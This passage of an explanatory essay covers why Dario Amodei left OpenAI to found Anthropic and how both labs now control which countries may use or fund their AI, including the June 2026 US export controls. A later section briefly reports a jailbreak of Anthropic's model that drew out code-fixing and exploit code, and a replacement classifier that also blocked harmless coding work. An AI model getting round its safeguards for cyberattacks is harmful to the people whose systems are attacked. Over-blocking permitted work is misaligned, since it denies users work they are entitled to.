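These were generous terms for people who were about to become competitors. The group could bargain for them because its members had led the work on GPT-3 and OpenAI needed the remaining researchers to build the next model. A year without poaching gave Altman time to replace the people he had lost. The hiring window probably also explains why the sources differ on how many people left. Six people announced their departure with Amodei, while Hagey writes that Amodei, his sister and nearly a dozen others had gone within weeks.

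In December 2020, Altman opened an all-staff video meeting with research news, as he usually did, and then handed over to Amodei. Amodei calmly said that he and six others were leaving to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Employees filled the chat with shocked emojis and exclamation marks, and wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Clark typed "I love you all", and all seven screens went black. OpenAI had removed the group from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. (Companies often cut off access when staff leave for a competitor, though they usually let them finish the meeting.)

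OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December in a post called *Organizational update from OpenAI*. Sources such as eWeek often mistakenly say he left in 2021, probably because Anthropic was founded that year. The difference is only a few weeks.

### A lab for about 50 people

A few hours after the call, the seven held their first meeting as founders. They had no work computers, chips or data, but they raised their glasses to the camera and, according to Long Yue, laughed more happily than they had in months. They wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after the fable that opens Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which some sparrows set out to find an owl to help them before they have worked out how to control one. Somebody already owned the web address, so they chose Anthropic.

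In 2021 Amodei wanted a safety research lab of about 50 people, but he also expected that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. Sutskever had given the same figure as an upper limit for the hardware in 2017, when OpenAI's need for money led to the countries plan. So Anthropic's founders faced the same need for money they had faced at OpenAI, and a small lab was unlikely to raise that much without selling something.

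Anthropic had about 160 employees by the summer of 2023 and thousands by the winter of 2025. On 19 November 2026 it listed on the Nasdaq and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's (TMTPost's) *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Each of the seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion. This wealth doesn't show that they left for the money, since nobody planning a lab of 50 people in 2020 could have counted on it. But it is relevant to one popular explanation of the split, that Amodei objected to selling AI.

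### Was it about products?

OpenAI gave a friendly version of that explanation in its announcement, saying the departing group was planning a project that "will probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to years of collaboration. OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks at the staff meeting, where he thanked Altman and said, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence".

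Amodei's writing from those weeks partly supports OpenAI's description. In a long memo that Hagey describes, he divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. So he accepted some selling, but wanted much less of it than OpenAI did.

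Fortune (2024) later described the disagreement more starkly, writing that Anthropic's founders left over concerns that OpenAI was putting commercialisation ahead of safety. Amodei rejected this on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, saying they had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the issue was how a company commercialised its technology.

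His denial about Microsoft seems odd after a quarrel in which he said that most of the Charter had been betrayed. But he could have accepted Microsoft's money and still have been furious about what Altman told him of the contract. Anthropic's later history also makes his denial easier to believe, because someone who objected to commerce in principle would hardly have built one of the world's most valuable companies. (It is also a convenient thing for the head of such a company to say.)

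OpenAI's new management structure is a better clue to the dispute. In the same announcement, OpenAI put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Altman said that making AI safer was "a key part of Mira's new role". Amodei had asked for a safety team that could overrule the people releasing products, and OpenAI instead made one executive responsible for both safety and products. There are reasonable arguments for this, since someone who knows a product well may be best placed to make it safe, but it leaves nobody outside the product side with the power to overrule it.

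### Was it about trust?

Amodei's later explanations are mostly about character. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he said he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not over technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but his superiors made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models. He said that working for someone who is "not an honest person" means contributing to something bad.

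He made the same argument more carefully to Chang in June 2026. He told her that Anthropic faces difficult safety decisions every day and that people there disagree with him too. He had similar disagreements at OpenAI, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". Leaving became necessary, he said, when he felt that people weren't honest and that their values were "not what they say they are". Business Today reported the interview but still attributed Anthropic's founding to his concerns about safety and governance, a simpler explanation that he had just said wasn't enough.

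The two explanations fit together in Hao's book, *Empire of AI*. Hao writes that Amodei and his co-founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and the other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei also thought that Altman told people whatever would win their agreement, and that they realised this too late. Many people work for a boss like that for years, but such dishonesty is a much stronger reason to leave if you think the boss may soon control the most dangerous technology in history.

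Hao's version is more convincing than either explanation alone because it accounts for both the years Amodei spent arguing and his decision to stop. His public tone changed between December 2020, when he said that he and OpenAI had the same goal, and 2026, when he told Chang that there was no point in arguing with people who don't share your vision. But his private opinion had changed long before he left. His notes from his time at OpenAI include the sentence "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", which Mowshowitz quotes from the New Yorker article. His warm words in 2020 were probably good manners or caution.

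### What the two sides promised not to say

Both sides had promised not to disparage each other in public, so they had reason to be cautious. OpenAI's announcement came out after the negotiations, so its friendliness is weak evidence of how anyone felt. The promise may also explain why Amodei's public answers are so general. When Chang asked him what the issues were "beyond the narrative", he told her about a "someone" he couldn't trust, but he didn't name Altman in that answer or describe any incident.

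Amodei was blunter in private. Long Yue and QbitAI both report that he called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in internal messages at Anthropic. During the crisis over Altman's firing in 2023, a communications executive asked him to delete such remarks in case they leaked. The executive may have been thinking of the agreement, or only of press coverage.

No published account says how long the promise lasts or exactly what it covers. By June 2026 Amodei had talked on camera about "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", which most people would call disparaging. Either the promise had expired by then or he thought leaving out the name was enough.

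The agreement restricts both men. If Altman thinks that Amodei left because he couldn't get control of the company, he may have been unable to say so. Neither man has published a detailed account of the final talks under his own name. Readers have had to rely on private notes and on sources who chose which incidents to pass on and had good reason to choose vivid ones.

### Did the two episodes cause the departure?

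A trigger is an event that makes someone leave at a particular moment. A contributing cause makes leaving more likely but isn't enough by itself. The reasons someone gives afterwards may be the ones they had at the time, or may only make a better story.

The failure of the talks in late 2020 triggered Amodei's departure. Both Chinese retellings call the countries plan a 导火索 (literally "fuse"), the usual Chinese word for something that sets off a conflict. But Amodei stayed for three more years to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the plan can't explain why he left in December 2020.

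The plan might still have contributed to his departure. When Amodei considered quitting over it in 2017, he would have had to look for another job. By 2020 he had a team that knew how to build the best language model in the world, and could start a company with it. His circumstances at OpenAI had also changed soon after the plan collapsed, because Altman promised to keep Brockman and Sutskever, who had reportedly proposed it, from running the lab. So his staying doesn't prove that he had stopped caring about the plan.

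The plan may have contributed to Amodei's departure by turning him against Brockman. Amodei thought Brockman's idea was close to treason, and three years later he told Altman that he couldn't work with Brockman. But the firings of 2017 and the fight over the language project had also damaged their relationship, and Hagey connects the promise of 2018 to the firings. It isn't possible to say how much of the hostility came from the plan.

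The plan fits less well with Amodei's complaints about Altman, who isn't reported to have thought of it. Nobody appears to have lied to Amodei about it, since Brockman told him which governments he had in mind. By the standard Amodei gave Chang, this was mostly a disagreement, and disagreements weren't enough to make him leave. But the plan does fit his complaint about people whose values aren't what they say they are, since OpenAI had promised to benefit all of humanity and some of its leaders were discussing an auction.

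Roose presents the episodes as part of a growing conviction. In Long Yue's summary, they led Amodei to conclude that people like these must never control AGI. Evidence from the time supports this account, which could otherwise be put down to hindsight. Amodei objected to the countries plan in writing in December 2017, and Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* describes his private notes as the work of several years. The Information's profile of him, which Ifeng translated in August 2026, also reports a long-standing fear that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some people at Anthropic joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online nickname, so some of his employees may find the fear a little excessive.

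The countries plan contributed to Amodei's departure, but probably only a little. Without it, he would very probably still have left, because he would still have found Microsoft's veto in the contract, Altman would still have accused him of plotting, and OpenAI would still have refused to let his team stop a release. If he had trusted Altman, it is hard to imagine him leaving in 2020 over an idea that Brockman had given up in 2017.

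The case that the West episode contributed to Amodei's departure is much weaker. If Altman made the proposal in the autumn of 2020, as the date of the Grammy video suggests, Kaplan had proposed a new company at least eight months earlier. Clark stopped the idea, and Amodei has no part in the argument in either retelling. The episode may have made Clark, one of the seven, more willing to go. For Amodei, it could at most have confirmed an opinion he already held, and it illustrates that opinion better than it explains why he left.

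IBTimes UK claimed less in its article than its headline implied. The article said the proposals had "reportedly deepened tensions" before Amodei left, which is fair for the countries plan and possible for the one involving Kanye West. The problem is that it focused on Vladimir Putin and West, who are much better known than a merger clause or a reporting line, when Amodei spent his last weeks at OpenAI negotiating over who could stop a product and whom he would report to.

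## How do OpenAI and Anthropic now decide which countries may use or fund their AI?

OpenAI now won't knowingly serve customers in Russia or China, which were among the possible buyers Brockman named in 2017. It publishes a list of places where developers can use its models through the API. In mid-2026 the list included the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI doesn't explain its choices or publish a separate list of excluded places.

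Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela are missing from the list. Most of the missing countries have a long history of bad relations with the United States. How a government treats its own people, which was one of Amodei's worries in 2017, seems to matter much less. The list includes Eritrea, Turkmenistan, Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so democracy can't be the test.

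OpenAI used to enforce the list loosely. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a warning that OpenAI emailed to a developer before it tightened its blocking on 9 July 2024. OpenAI also blocks people who pay from an unsupported country, according to its help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. RTÉ reports that some people in China still reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which disguise their location. The ban therefore probably does little to stop a determined individual in Moscow or Shanghai, but it does stop a Russian ministry from signing a contract and openly building its systems on OpenAI's models.

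### What OpenAI sells to governments

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries. A government that joins gets help building data centres in its country, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a national startup fund that OpenAI helps to raise. In return it invests in Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI began in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank. Participating countries also help pay for the new infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). OpenAI wanted ten projects with countries in the first phase.

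OpenAI presents this as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines partly as preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". Its first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI described a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which would need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. It expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE would put money into Stargate's American sites as well, and would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". (An article carried by OODA Loop says that an enhanced version would be free to everyone there. OpenAI's own announcement promises only access.)

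G42, an Emirati AI company, is paying for the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. When the partners announced the project, they had agreed on only the first 200 megawatts. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will run it.

*OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that some China hardliners in Washington objected on national security grounds. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the programme as a way for countries that can't afford to develop AI to shape their own future with it. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he said. G42's chief technology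 officer, who was on stage with him, was more restrained, saying it was probably "as sovereign as it will get".

In a separate paper addressing the security worry, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models or intellectual property without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risks before deploying each new model. It accepts that some advanced models may be too dangerous for some locations, and says it is talking to the US officials who oversee export controls.

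These promises protect the models better than they protect the computers. If OpenAI fell out with Abu Dhabi, it could stop sending new models and, if its encryption held, keep the existing ones secret. But it couldn't remove the chips, and a government that seized them could train its own models.

### How far this is from an auction

| | Countries plan (2017) | OpenAI for Countries (since 2025) |
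|---|---|---|
| What governments get | Rights to an AGI that didn't exist | Data centres and a localised ChatGPT |
| Possible buyers | Nuclear powers, including Russia and China | Governments that Washington accepts |
| Rivalry between buyers | A bidding war, in the critics' accounts | None needed, since many countries can join |
| Role of the US government | One of the buyers | Partner and gatekeeper |

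Countries don't have to bid against each other for ChatGPT, because one country buying it for its schools doesn't stop its neighbour from buying the same service. OpenAI also keeps the models and can change the terms or cut off a customer, whereas the bidders of 2017 would have wanted rights that OpenAI couldn't take back.

OpenAI's current programme still resembles the countries plan in some ways. Governments are helping to pay for the computers OpenAI needs, which was the original purpose of the countries plan. The sales pitch also depends partly on fear of being left behind. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the programme for OpenAI, warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries may pull further ahead while others fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". His warning sounds a little like Brockman's reported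 pitch, but the danger he describes is mostly economic. A country that declines would have slower growth or worse public services, but it wouldn't lose exclusive rights to AGI to an enemy.

OpenAI still treats China as a rival and says its programme will help the United States counter Chinese influence. The Decoder points out that partner countries would be cooperating under American leadership instead of gaining independence. So OpenAI no longer needs its customers to fear one another, but it is inviting them to join the American side of a rivalry with China.

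Klonick, Farrow and Marantz discussed the countries plan alongside Altman's dealings in the Gulf. This is reasonable for assessing Altman's judgement, since both involve giving a powerful technology to governments that don't answer to voters. But it would be unfair to call the Abu Dhabi project a second countries plan, because OpenAI announced it publicly and worked it out with the US government, and the product already existed.

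### Anthropic's rule about owners

Anthropic also keeps a list of supported places, and since September 2025 it has considered who owns its customers as well as where they are. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it barred any organisation controlled from a place where it doesn't offer its products. That includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. Previously, a Chinese company could buy Claude through a subsidiary it set up in Singapore, for example.

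Anthropic argues that the law may require a Chinese company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its managers prefer and even if it moves an office abroad. Anthropic also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. China is the only country named in the announcement, but The Decoder reports that the rule also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

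Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That is true of limits based on ownership, but OpenAI had already been blocking traffic from within China for more than a year. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

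In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to advocate "strong export controls" to keep authoritarian countries from developing the most advanced AI. Chip controls matter most for this because a lab can't train a leading model without enough chips. Amodei has publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

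The policy also serves Anthropic's business interests, as Amodei's critics say, because Chinese labs compete with the company and often charge less. But Amodei objected to authoritarian buyers before Anthropic existed, and the ban on Chinese-owned customers cost the company a significant amount of money.

### Amodei and the Gulf

Anthropic's position on Gulf money is harder to defend. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

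Amodei thought the Gulf had at least $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading labs without some of it. He distinguished taking a government's money from giving it control of the AI supply chain. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East, which is close to what OpenAI had just agreed to do in Abu Dhabi. An investor gets a share of the profits, whereas a country that hosts the computers may be able to use them for military power or to pressure democracies.

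The distinction is sound, and Bostrom's proposal to sell shares to governments also relies on it. But Amodei himself recognized its weakness, which is that an investor who may put in more money next year has some influence this year without asking for anything in writing. He proposed that Anthropic find out how much it could raise without making concessions, and then refuse if investors asked for any.

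He also expected people to call him a hypocrite. He argued that someone can consistently want a rule against a practice and still reluctantly follow it when no such rule exists and every competitor does it. That may be true, but OpenAI's leaders could defend much of their own conduct the same way. In this message, Amodei described commercial pressure weakening one of his principles, and he had left OpenAI partly because he expected that to happen there.

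Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in a $13 billion funding round on 2 September 2025, two days before it barred Chinese-owned customers. In February 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, co-led another Anthropic round. MGX is also one of OpenAI's partners in the American Stargate project. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, and his company is paying for the buildings of OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend partly on money he oversees.

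### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government took over the decision about foreign users from Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

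Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describes how the government learned of the discovery almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including other labs' models.

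The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

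The order covered people inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

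Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all the other models Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do that too. If those tests are right, China already had the capabilities that the order withheld.

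The government never published an account as detailed as Anthropic's, so most of what is known about the jailbreak comes from the company, which had reason to play it down. Officials had some reason to be careful, because Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public. It then released one behind safeguards, so it was unsurprising that a hole in those safeguards alarmed people. But Nolan reports that a quarrel over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had already deepened hostility to the company among Trump's technology officials. They might have called a company they were on better terms with and given it a week to fix the problem.

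The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, note that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine its most advanced models before release and to give them computing power for their research. Fortune (2026) interprets these promises as an attempt to resolve security concerns early and avoid another delay.

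Anthropic had asked for stronger export controls for years before becoming, somewhat ironically, the first AI lab to lose a model to them. Its stated position is consistent, though. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear standards that apply equally to every developer, and a letter with a 90-minute deadline falls far short of that.

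### Who could stop a countries plan now?

If the head of a leading lab decided next year to let governments bid for its best model, employees would probably find it harder to stop the plan than in 2017. The reported obstacle then was employees who talked about quitting, which worked because OpenAI had about 60 people and little else of value. A lab with thousands of employees can lose 20 of them and carry on, and many of them own shares that would lose value if they caused a crisis.

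Employees have also used this power to support their boss. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Staff could probably still stop a plan that nearly all of them found appalling, such as an auction that included Russia. They are much less likely to stop a series of smaller deals with friendlier governments. Leaking may now be their most dependable way to resist such deals. The public learned of Amodei's message about the Gulf through a leak.

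Boards have the clearest legal authority, but OpenAI's board showed in 2023 that this authority has little effect when staff and investors want the opposite. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the power to choose a majority of the directors. This could make Anthropic's board more independent than most, but the trust has never faced a similar public test. Nobody has reported that the trust objected to the Gulf money.

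Investors can act faster. Jassy's calls led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models about a day later, although he seems to have wanted only to report a security flaw. An investor will stop a deal that threatens its money or reputation. But an Abu Dhabi fund is unlikely to object to a sale to Abu Dhabi, so a lab that raises more money from governments can rely less on its shareholders to block deals with them.

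The US government is by far the strongest check. It could quickly forbid a sale to Russia or China, and after June 2026 no lab can doubt that it would. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders could imagine the US government as one of several bidders, but today they would need its permission before taking bids.

But the same government also promotes sales. Capacity reports that the Abu Dhabi project benefited when the Trump administration scrapped Biden-era chip restrictions. The Commerce Department is setting up a "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the department's current term.) *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department chose 33 groups of companies for its export programme and offered them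 priority in export reviews.

OpenAI is an "anchor partner" in that programme, which supported its agreement with Chile the same month. The agreement covers training for civil servants and help for startups, but it is non-binding and specifies no investment, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. The department's own agreement with Qatar is much larger. It allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

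Washington sometimes allows sales to its rivals. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Export controls therefore block only the sales the government opposes, so a lab could still sell to a country the government wants to please. A law of the kind Anthropic asks for would help somewhat, because it would be harder for officials to punish a company they disliked or to approve without scrutiny a sale they favoured.

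An open auction that included Russia and China would very probably fail today, and much faster than the countries plan did. But the US government would help a lab sell a rich, friendly autocracy early access to its best model. The main objectors would again be the lab's own employees, who have less power to stop such a sale than OpenAI's 60 employees had in 2017.
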